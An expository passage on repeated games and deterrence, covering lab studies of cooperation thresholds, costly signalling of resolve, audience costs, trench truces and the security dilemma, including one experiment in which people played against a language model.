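Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2017) studies strangers who see only a few of each other's past moves, in a population where a few people have fixed habits. If g is greater than l, then under mild assumptions the only stable outcome is for everyone without a fixed habit to defect. Someone with a bad record will probably defect again, and when g is greater than l, people gain less by defecting against a likely defector than against a likely cooperator. They would therefore cooperate more with people who have bad records. If l is greater than g, people have more reason to defect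 against someone with a bad record, so cooperation can survive. They cooperate with a partner who has a clean record, defect against one with two or more recorded defections, and sometimes defect after seeing one. The cap trade, where g and l are equal, is on the boundary between the two cases.

A larger l thus makes cooperation harder for Bill and Rose, who start out unsure of each other, but it can help strangers cooperate by giving them the reason they need to shun people with bad records.

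### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested both thresholds on their pooled data, which cover 2,415 people and 157,170 choices in 32 versions of the game. The next table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round, by whether δ met each threshold.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the patience threshold | 34 | 14 | 17 |
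| δ at or above the patience threshold | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| δ below the risk-dominance threshold | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| δ at or above the risk-dominance threshold | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The first two rows and the last two group the same people in different ways. With experience, most people learn not to cooperate when cooperation isn't an equilibrium. But even after fifteen games, only about half cooperate when it is. In games between the two thresholds, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a single exchange. This contradicts a common assumption in economics that players who could sustain cooperation will do so.

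Passing the risk-dominance threshold doesn't guarantee much cooperation. At a δ of 0.875, 86 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game when g and l were both about 0.33, but at most 35 per cent did when g was 0.5 and l was 3.5. Cooperation was risk dominant in both games, but for cooperating to be worthwhile, a player had to expect at least a 5 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator in the first game and a 35 per cent chance in the second. Across the games where cooperation was risk dominant, a required chance 10 percentage points lower was associated with about 11 points more cooperation by the fifteenth game.

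The belief threshold is therefore more useful as a continuous measure than as a cutoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether it predicts behaviour better than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold does, because the two measures were very closely correlated in the games experimenters had chosen.

People also seem to revise their beliefs as they play. A person whose partner cooperated in the first round of one game was 12 percentage points more likely to start the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. People were about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5. A group whose members start near the belief threshold could drift towards cooperation or defection depending on whom they happen to meet first.

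Dal Bó and Fréchette found no consistent link between cooperation and risk aversion, altruism or gender in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In one of the studies they review, most people said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. Cooperation in these games therefore seems to depend more on players' calculations about each other than on their kindness.

The estimated share of players who follow grim trigger ranges from zero to 43 per cent across 17 versions of the game. In the version closest to the cap trade, with g and l at 0.4 and δ at 0.75, the estimates were 32 per cent for grim trigger, 39 per cent for tit for tat and 14 per cent for always defecting. These three strategies accounted for most players in 15 of the 17 versions. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. The exact shares are uncertain, because two people who cooperate throughout never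 reveal how they would have reacted to a defection. But a player who assumes that the partner will either retaliate or always defect is roughly right.

### A grim trigger that nobody could doubt

Experimenters can find out how much of the missing cooperation comes from doubt about the partner by removing that doubt. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students play 24 repeated games against a computer and told them that it would follow grim trigger. The students had to pass a quiz on how the strategy worked, and in every round the screen showed them what the computer was about to do.

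Mutual cooperation earned a student 75 points a round, mutual defection earned 30, and defecting on a cooperating computer earned 120. These payoffs put the patience threshold at 1/2. Since the students knew the computer's strategy, the belief threshold no longer mattered. They should have cooperated throughout when the chance of another round was above 1/2 and defected throughout when it was below.

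First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues note that people respond much less strongly to this chance when they play each other. A known threat therefore helps people act on the value of future rounds.

The students still made many mistakes, and only two of the 100 made the best choice every time. At a chance of 0.7, a player could expect 250 points by cooperating throughout and 190 by defecting throughout, yet almost a quarter defected at once. At lower chances, many cooperated when they should not have. On average, students began 11.5 of the 24 games by cooperating, when the best number was 8. They cooperated too little in later rounds, 12.6 times on average instead of 18.

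Cooperation fell short in later rounds partly because of what Duffy and colleagues call "sniping". A player would cooperate for a few rounds and then defect, apparently hoping the current round was the last. But the chance of another round stayed the same however long the game had lasted, so waiting didn't help the player predict when it would end. Students who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to snipe, so confusion doesn't fully explain it. A few snipers were lucky with their timing and earned more than they would have with the best strategy.

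Fifty-two per cent of the students cooperated at least once after they had defected in the same game. This could only lose them points, because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Some may have pressed the wrong button earlier or wanted to test whether the computer would really keep defecting. But 24 per cent did this in three or more games, which suggests that they were inattentive or had not understood that the computer would never return to cooperation. People may also be used to partners who forgive them after an apology.

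The experiment shows that a fully known threat removes the fear of being exploited and, when the future is valuable enough, makes cooperation much more common. The threat can't make cooperation worthwhile when the future is worth too little, and it doesn't stop people from miscalculating or betting that the game is about to end. Under grim trigger, each of these errors also ends all later cooperation. A forgiving strategy would have let the students who tried to make amends return to cooperating, but it would have been a weaker threat. With these payoffs, tit for tat deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least 0.75.

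### Talking first

People who can't prove what strategy they will follow can still talk about it. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) used conversation to test whether doubt about other players keeps people from cooperating. They first extended the belief threshold to groups of different sizes, since each member of a larger group has more people to be unsure about. They then changed the group size and the payoffs together so that the effects should have cancelled out. As predicted, the rate of successful cooperation stayed about the same, although the model was less accurate about what people did in the first round.

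Vespa and colleagues then let people exchange messages before playing a version of the game in which almost nobody had managed to keep cooperating. Cooperation in later rounds rose from under 1 per cent to 80 per cent. The payoffs and the value of future rounds had not changed, so the players must have lacked confidence in each other before. But when the researchers lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, talking did not help at all. Talking can remove doubt about whether others will cooperate, but it can't make up for future rounds that matter too little to the players.

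Talking may not remove all the doubt either. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) tested this by changing only S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If talking made players certain of each other, they would have no reason to care about S. In the experiment, 132 students played repeated games with T at 100, R at 90, P at 80, S at either 70 or 0, and a δ of 0.75. In normalised terms, g was always 1 and l was either 1 or 8. Some students could chat for a minute before each game. Andres also asked them how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate.

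| | Belief needed | Mean stated belief, last game | First-round cooperation, last game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, l = 1 | 33% | 41% | 53% | 51% |
| No chat, l = 8 | 80% | 16% | 19% | 22% |
| Chat, l = 1 | 33% | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Chat, l = 8 | 80% | 69% | 70% | 78% |

Chatting greatly increased both confidence and cooperation, but students who had chatted still cooperated less when they stood to lose more from being cheated. Some conversations were mostly cheerful agreement, while in others the students discussed risk and trust. The stated beliefs are only rough evidence, because Andres did not pay the students for accuracy, but they were close to the actual rates of cooperation when l was 8.

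Chatting also changed the strategies people seemed to follow. When l was 8, the estimated share who always defected fell from 79 to 13 per cent, and the share following grim trigger rose from 7 to 54 per cent. Grim trigger may therefore become common only after people have some assurance that the other side will cooperate.

The students who chatted when l was 1 cooperated more than those who faced the grim-trigger computer, although g was also 1 in that experiment and the chance of another round was similar. The groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But conversation may do more than reveal a strategy. People may also explain the game to each other or feel bound by their promises.

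People also cooperate more with a machine when they can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a similar experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against GPT-5.2, a language model from late 2025. With their payoffs and a δ of 0.8, cooperating was the better choice only if a player believed the chance of meeting a cooperator was at least about 27 per cent. Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI and in 84 per cent when they could chat before each game. Letting them chat before every round added less than one percentage point.

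The AI started by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games, whether or not it could chat. Many people who could not talk to it therefore defected against a partner that was ready to cooperate. One conversation was enough to change this, and Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversations added little because the AI rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation to repair.

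They also compared what the players said with what they did, counting messages from people and the AI together. Players who promised to cooperate as long as the other side did kept their word 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Threats were less reliable. In games with a chat before every round, 108 threats were followed by a defection, and the players carried out only half of them. Most of the 108 must have come from the AI, because people made only about 14 threats in those games, although Anwar and Georgalos describe this as a finding about the human participants.

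The chance to keep talking may explain why so many of these threats were not carried out. When the players could not chat, the AI punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. When they could chat before every round, punishments lasted only 0.85 rounds on average, and people let 68 per cent of defections go unpunished. This fits Farrell and Maskin's argument about renegotiation. Talking beforehand can give Rose the confidence to send her first cap, but she has less reason to fear Bill's threat if she can also talk to him after keeping a cap.

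## Showing readiness as a signal of resolve

Suppose Bill writes to Rose that he will stop trading for good if she ever keeps her cap. She can't tell from the letter whether he means it, because a trader who would forgive her within a week might send the same letter. It is easy to send and might keep her honest. Any gesture that is easy to make has this weakness. Rose learns about Bill's resolve only if he does something that a more forgiving trader would be less willing to do.

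In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can show its resolve. It can *sink costs* by paying now for something expensive, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens later. Or it can *tie its hands* by arranging a penalty that it suffers only if someone challenges it and it backs down. Fearon was thinking mainly of leaders who lose support at home if they fail to carry out a threat, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. Bill's promise to pay his neighbour 25 if he ever forgave a cheat would tie his hands in the same way.

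### What a display has to cost

Suppose a government holds an island that a neighbouring country wants. A resolved government values the island at 20 and would fight for it. Fighting is worth 5 to it, after allowing for the cost of the war and the risk of losing. An unresolved government values the island at 10 and would give it up without a fight, which leaves it with 0.

If the neighbour thinks the government is unresolved, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will challenge. If a military display convinces it that the government is resolved, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Some risk remains because the neighbour might want the island enough to fight for it. The table shows what each kind of government can expect, before subtracting the cost of the display.

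| | No display | Convincing display | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unresolved government** | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 4 |
| **Resolved government** | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 | 6 |

An unresolved government would copy any display that cost less than 4, so the neighbour could learn nothing from such a display. A resolved government would accept a cost of up to 6, so a display that costs between 4 and 6 lets the neighbour tell the two types of government apart.

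Sunk costs can signal resolve only if the resolved government has more to lose from a challenge than the unresolved one, so they suit a government that would fight but would much rather not have to. Here the resolved government loses 15 when a challenge comes (20 minus 5), while the unresolved government loses 10. If fighting were worth 12 to the resolved government instead of 5, it would lose only 8 and would accept a sunk cost of at most 3.2 for the display. Any sunk cost large enough to discourage the unresolved government from making the display would then also discourage the resolved one, so no sunk cost could separate the two.

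Now suppose the government ties its hands with a public vow to defend the island, and would suffer a penalty k for breaking it. An unresolved government that makes the vow keeps the island 80 per cent of the time and backs down the other 20 per cent, so it expects

0.8 × 10 − 0.2k = 8 − 0.2k.

The unresolved government gets 4 by staying silent, so it gains nothing by copying the resolved one if the penalty k is at least 20. The penalty has to be five times the sunk cost because an unresolved government that copied would incur it only one time in five. Neither government actually incurs it, because the unresolved one stays silent and the resolved one fights if challenged. The resolved government therefore keeps the full 17, compared with 13 if it had spent 4 on a display. In Fearon's model, leaders likewise do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of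 war.

This calculation assumes that fighting would be worse for the unresolved government than the penalty. If it would lose only 12 by fighting, it would rather fight than take the penalty of 20. Making the vow would then give it an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, compared with 4 for staying silent. The vow would still deter the neighbour, but only because making it would give even an unresolved government a reason to fight.

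### When tied hands bring more war

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) found that tied hands can lead to more wars than sunk costs when the penalty for backing down is either large enough to make an unresolved government fight or too small to stop it from bluffing.

The island example can illustrate both. Suppose the government is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved, and that a neighbour challenges it 40 per cent of the time when unable to tell which.

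| Signal | Who sends it | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 4 | Resolved only | 10% |
| Penalty of 20, fighting even worse for the unresolved | Resolved only | 10% |
| Penalty of 20, fighting costs the unresolved 12 | Both, and both would fight | 20% |
| Penalty of 4 | Both, but only the resolved would fight | 20% |

In the first two rows, war breaks out only when the government is resolved (half the time) and the neighbour challenges anyway (a fifth of the time). In the third row, an unresolved government fights as well. In the last row, the penalty is so small that an unresolved government prefers to bluff, expecting 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4. Because the neighbour knows that the vow may be a bluff, it challenges more often, which leads to war more often when the government is resolved.

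In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real crisis. One possible explanation is that leaders can create only limited penalties for themselves.

A somewhat larger penalty doesn't always help. If the penalty in the last row rose from 2 to 4, both kinds of government would still make the vow and the neighbour would learn no more from it. But the expected payoff of an unresolved government would fall from 5.2 to 4.4, because it would face a larger penalty each time a neighbour called its bluff. A larger penalty helps only once it discourages some bluffing. Sawada and colleagues conclude that a government can sometimes gain from a lower maximum on the audience costs it can create.

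### Choosing the signal in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose a third method for governments that cannot create large audience costs. The government commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule sets which visible act the government will take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it turns out to be unresolved, and the neighbour knows the rule. When a dispute arises, the government learns its resolve, carries out the prescribed act and remains free to fight or back down.

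Under such a rule, the act no longer has to be expensive. In the island example, a sunk-cost display has to cost at least 4 only because an unresolved government might copy it. If the rule prevents copying, the two kinds of government only need to do visibly different things. One can do nothing, and the other can take the cheapest act that the neighbour will notice, such as sending a patrol boat round the island at a cost of 1.

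The expected cost of signalling is then lowest when the less likely kind of government performs the costly act. The next table shows this expected cost for two probabilities that the government is the resolved kind.

| | 30% chance of being resolved | 80% chance of being resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, a resolved government spends 4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Rule: a resolved government sends the boat | 0.3 | 0.8 |
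| Reversed rule: an unresolved government sends the boat | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the government will probably be resolved, it should adopt the reversed rule, under which it sends a patrol boat only when it won't fight. An empty sea then signals resolve, which Sawada and colleagues call a "reversal of meaning". An unresolved government does badly under this rule because it pays for the boat and reveals its weakness, but this rarely happens, and what the government saves by not sending a boat in all the other cases outweighs the loss.

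In their formal model, the challenger also has private information, namely how much it wants the prize. Let v be this value, c its cost of war, w the defender's chance of winning and q the chance that the defender will fight. The challenger attacks if

v > qc/(1 − qw).

In one numerical example, c is 0.4, w is 0.6 and v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.5. A challenger who is sure of resistance attacks only if v is above 1, which happens 60 per cent of the time, while one who is sure that the defender will concede always attacks. An unresolved defender values the prize at 0.8 and could raise its chance of keeping it from zero to 40 per cent by passing for a resolved one, so without a rule the display has to cost 0.32. With a rule, the least costly act available, at 0.1, is enough.

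War is as likely under the rule as with ordinary sunk costs, because the challenger learns the defender's resolve in both cases. Sawada and colleagues prove that, if a sufficiently low-cost act is available, the rule is always better for the defender than audience costs too small to stop bluffing. Large audience costs are better still, because a defender who can create them incurs no cost. The proofs depend on the defender gaining, on average, from revealing its resolve. This holds for several common distributions of the challenger's value, as long as that value tends to be large compared with the cost of war.

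An unresolved government has an incentive to break either rule. If the resolved government is supposed to send the boat, an unresolved one could gain 3 by sending it too (4 from deterrence, minus the cost of the boat). Under the reversed rule, an unresolved government could gain 5 by keeping its boat in port (4 from deterrence, plus the saved cost of the boat). The government therefore needs a stronger commitment to keep to the reversed rule.

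Sawada and colleagues suggest that a government could use laws or automated systems to bind itself to planned measures. They cite DEFCON, the American scale of military alert levels, which links each level of threat to measures planned in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any lowering of the alert, but he also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. This shows that a planned measure can be visible and costly. It doesn't show that a government can bind itself to the measure, since McNamara was discussing when to change the alert. A law would also have to depend on the government's own resolve, which outsiders can't check, and a leader who turned out to be unresolved would have a strong reason to pressure the officials who assessed it. Sawada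 and colleagues leave to later research the case in which a government can sometimes override its rule.

### Displays that change the fight

Real displays of readiness usually fit more than one of Fearon's categories. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning, so a government that has mobilised has more reason to fight. Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects together in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that bluffing becomes possible. A neighbour that backs down after a mobilisation may also be responding to the troops themselves, whatever it thinks of the government's resolve.

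Governments sometimes station a small force abroad as a "tripwire". The force is too weak to stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths are supposed to commit the home country to fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that such forces do not deter. According to the article, North Korea held back from attacking the South in 1949 because a substantial American force was there, and attacked in 1950 when only a small one remained. The article also argues that a large enough British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War. The claim about Belgium cannot be tested. The Korean comparison is suggestive, but much else changed between 1949 and 1950, including the communist victory in China.

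Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. *Instalment costs* are ones the government will pay in the future whether or not anyone challenges it, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* are ones it pays now but can offset if it carries out its threat. Money spent on bomb shelters, for example, is wasted unless war comes, in which case the shelters are valuable even if they don't affect who wins.

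Reducible costs help a resolved government more than an unresolved one. Suppose the government in the island example spends money on shelters and would recover all of it in a war. If it is resolved, it expects to recover the money 20 per cent of the time, so it would spend up to 7.5, compared with 6 on a display whose cost it could not recover. An unresolved government that never fights recovers nothing, so a cost of 4 still deters it from copying the display.

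Quek uses this idea to explain why governments pay attention to gestures that add little to military strength. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the Guantánamo base in Cuba. Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. This was among the last reports to reach the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Others arrived at about the same time, including one of a higher nuclear alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

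### How people read costly signals

All these models assume that the other side draws the right conclusion from a costly act. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports experiments in which people played deterrence games and one player could pay to back up a threat. Players with high resolve paid more often, as the theory predicts, but opponents were no more likely to give way after a costly threat than after a free one. Even free threats deterred 51 per cent of opponents online and 56 per cent in a laboratory.

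The costly threat in those games carried a fairly low cost, 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. In his later study, Quek varied the cost. He asked 1,707 American adults to read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

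| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high penalties both made the threat more believable, but low ones did not, as one would expect if an unresolved country could easily bear them. Fearon had also suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low.

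The four rows are hard to compare. When the cost is 0, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. In every row except the one for reducible costs, that gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10. Participants evidently reacted to the wording as well as to the cost.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put hypothetical crises to members of the Israeli parliament, since people who make decisions about war may judge signals differently from the general public. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was, and the public responded to both as well. However, judging resolve in a survey is easier than deciding whether to give way, and in Quek's earlier games the signal failed when players had to make that decision.

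Rose needs to know whether Bill would cooperate in the first place, as well as whether he is ready to retaliate. Lang et al. studied signals of willingness to cooperate with 1,440 Americans who formed groups and decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Costly signals brought the more cooperative people together, and those groups would have won most contests against the others. The signal had no such effect when the researchers told people to send it, so sending it did not itself make anyone more cooperative. Contrary to the usual theory, low-cost signals sorted people better than high-cost ones. A high-cost signal may therefore suit a threat better than an offer to cooperate.

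### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Tying one's hands signals resolve only if backing down would be damaging and the other side knows it. Many survey experiments have found that citizens disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then does nothing. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked whether people in the threatened country expect this disapproval.

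In an October 2025 experiment, 1,404 Americans considered a dispute between the United States and a fictional country over an American military base. The country's leader did nothing in either version of the dispute, but in one had first threatened to remove the base by force. The share of participants who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same whether the country was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points), although many theorists have expected democratic leaders to suffer more.

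Before learning the outcome, participants were also 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack if the leader had made a threat. This doesn't prove that the expected loss of support made the threat believable, because Takei and colleagues compared a threat with no threat, and people often believe threats that leaders lose nothing by making.

Historians have found less support for the theory. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Takei and colleagues report evidence that Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics even in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy announced his blockade on television.

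These cases could understate the effect. If a leader would obviously suffer badly for backing down, opponents may give way before a crisis begins, and historians will have no crisis to study. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018), Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. This does not directly contradict the finding that tied hands can bring more war, because that finding compares tied hands with sunk costs. But it means that the danger of leaders locking themselves into a fight could be smaller than the benefit of deterring challenges.

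Sawada and colleagues reviewed this literature, which includes a 2026 meta-analysis of historical cases by Shiping Tang. They found evidence for audience costs but much less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to bind a leader. In the island example, many leaders would then face a penalty closer to 4 than to 20, and their opponents would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

### Watching deterrence happen in a game

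It is hard to tell from history whether a display or threat worked, because a government that didn't attack may never have intended to. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, designed a wargame called Tantalus to get around this problem. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), three players each lead an imaginary country, building up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing while fending off the other two. The game lasts 12 to 18 rounds, each with four phases: planning, threats, revision and execution.

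Players first choose an action, which could be a conventional, cyber or nuclear attack. They then receive any threats from the others. If a threat is relevant to a player's planned action, the player may change the action before carrying it out. The researchers can therefore see when a player who planned to attack decides not to.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats were about as likely to deter a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, but players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack. Booth and Reddie suspect that players had resigned themselves to cyberattacks as inevitable. Threatening to respond with a cyberattack was less effective than threatening to respond with nuclear weapons.

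Cyber weapons are hard to display. A country can test a missile in public and still have its other missiles, but if it demonstrates a way into a rival's computer network, the rival can block it. A government that wants to show it is ready to retaliate may therefore do better to display some other means of doing so.

Booth and Reddie's article doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much difference a threat made. Only players who received a relevant threat had a chance to reconsider their plans, and that chance alone might have led some of them to change their minds. This matters less for the comparison between nuclear and cyber threats, since players had the chance in both cases. The players risked only losing a game, and it is unclear whether national leaders would respond in the same way. Still, the results suggest that threats can change people's plans without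 an expensive display behind them, which fits the effect of free threats in Quek's experiments.

### Accurate shots at harmless targets

Soldiers in the First World War found an easy way to show that they were ready to retaliate. On quieter parts of the Western Front, British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided doing serious harm. They might leave each other alone at mealtimes, or shell the same empty place at the same hour each day. The sociologist Tony Ashworth described these arrangements in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), drawing on soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod interpreted them as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each unit would have been safer if it weakened the enemy opposite, but both were better off holding their fire than fighting, and they expected to face each other again the next day.

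During these truces, soldiers deliberately showed how accurately they could shoot. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. Gunners placed a few shells precisely where they would hurt nobody. If one side broke the truce, the other might return two or three shots for each one it received, and then the truce could resume.

The snipers' display used only a few bullets, a far smaller expense than Fearon's theory of sunk costs seems to require. It was informative because a poor marksman could not copy it, however many bullets he used. The enemy could also see that men who could hit such a small target were choosing not to hit people. The shots therefore showed restraint as well as ability, whereas a mobilised army shows only that it is ready to fight.

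But the holes in the wall showed little about whether the snipers would retaliate. The men opposite had other reasons to expect retaliation, including earlier exchanges of fire and the snipers' commanders wanting them to shoot. A display of skill is most useful when the other side doubts that a party can hit back. Rose knows that Bill can keep his cap, but she doubts that he would go on keeping it once forgiving her had become the better choice for him.

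The truces show that enemies could restrain each other without a formal agreement or anyone to enforce one, even while their commanders were ordering them to fight. It is unclear how much the displays contributed, because nobody compared otherwise similar stretches of the front with and without them. Soldiers may have had time for target practice on cottages because their sector was already quiet, and they may have held their fire partly to avoid giving away their own positions. The truces also weren't grim triggers, because soldiers answered a breach with a limited burst of fire and could then resume the truce.

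Commanders eventually disrupted many of the truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Units could fake a bombardment by aiming at nothing, but raids were harder to fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof. The raids made further attacks likely whatever the men in the trenches wanted, so soldiers who showed their accuracy by shooting at a wall could no longer assure the enemy that holding fire would keep them safe.

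## When a display of readiness provokes

If Bill shows that he could manage without Rose's caps, his threat to stop trading becomes more believable, but he might also be preparing to cheat her. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people attack each other for gain, safety and reputation. Someone who sees a neighbour arming usually can't tell which of these motives is behind it.

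### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that governments face this problem because many of the steps they take to make their own countries safer make other countries less safe. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thought they were right, but that they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

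People who don't recognise the dilemma make it worse. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. A government that reasons like this will treat any objection to its weapons as a sign of bad intentions, and may respond by building more.

### How a display can raise the bar for trust

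Suppose Bill and Rose both have a δ of 0.75. By the belief threshold worked out earlier, Rose should send her first cap if she thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that Bill follows grim trigger. Bill rents a market stall in her town to show that he could carry out his threat, since he could sell caps to other people there if she ever cheated him. But if he is a cheat himself, he could use the stall to sell copies of the cap she sends him and take some of her customers.

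Suppose this would cost her an extra 3. Her payoff from sending a cap to a defector falls from 0 to −3, so l rises from 0.5 to (1 + 3)/(3 − 1) = 2. The belief she needs is now

(0.25 × 2) / [1 − 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 − 2)] = 0.5/1.125 = 44%.

The stall therefore helps only if it raises her trust by more than it raises the level she needs. A belief of 30 per cent would have been enough for her to send her cap before Bill rented the stall, but now she needs 44 per cent. If she began at 30 per cent, the stall can persuade her only if traders who follow grim trigger are almost twice as likely to rent stalls as traders who always defect. If she began at 17 per cent, they would have to be four times as likely. This is unlikely, because the stall is at least as useful to a cheat.

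Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. According to Jervis, the best situation is when a country loses little if others exploit it but a lot if cooperation breaks down. In the cap trade, this means a small gap between P and S and a large one between R and P.

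### Jervis's two conditions

Whether one side's readiness frightens the other depends partly on whether people can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | Most dangerous: even satisfied countries prepare to attack | Dilemma remains, but countries can often be safe together |
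| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest: countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Once war seemed likely, each army had a reason to move first. They were wrong about land war, since trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage. At sea, they knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. The contrast between the armies and navies supports Jervis's argument, although he admits that his theory can't easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises.

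Offensive and defensive preparations are often hard to tell apart. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive. Hitler built fortifications, which could protect one border while his army attacked across another.

Even in the safest world, where defence is cheaper than attack and easy to recognise, a government can do little to prove its good intentions by adopting a defensive posture, because many aggressive governments will also invest in defence. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that governments can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive preparations look different and neither has the advantage.

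### Gestures that an untrustworthy side can't afford

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how two sides can reassure each other even when they begin with little trust. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model and tested it in a laboratory. In the model, a side is trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it. A patient trader facing grim trigger is trustworthy in this sense.

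In their version, either kind of player gets 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating with a defector. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and these two payoffs are swapped for an untrustworthy player. The players play twice, and a number α multiplies all the payoffs in the first round. If α is 0.2, for instance, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

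Suppose each player thinks the other has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, and takes cooperation in the first round as proof of trustworthiness. The table shows the total each kind of player can expect from its first move if other trustworthy players start by cooperating and other untrustworthy players start by defecting.

| First-round stakes (α) | Trustworthy, cooperates | Trustworthy, defects | Untrustworthy, cooperates | Untrustworthy, defects |
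|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are low, an untrustworthy player cooperates too, in order to exploit the other's trust in the second round. When they are high, even a trustworthy player won't take the risk. In between, only the trustworthy player cooperates, so the gesture is informative. If t is the initial chance that the other player is trustworthy, and t is below 1/2, the stakes have to satisfy

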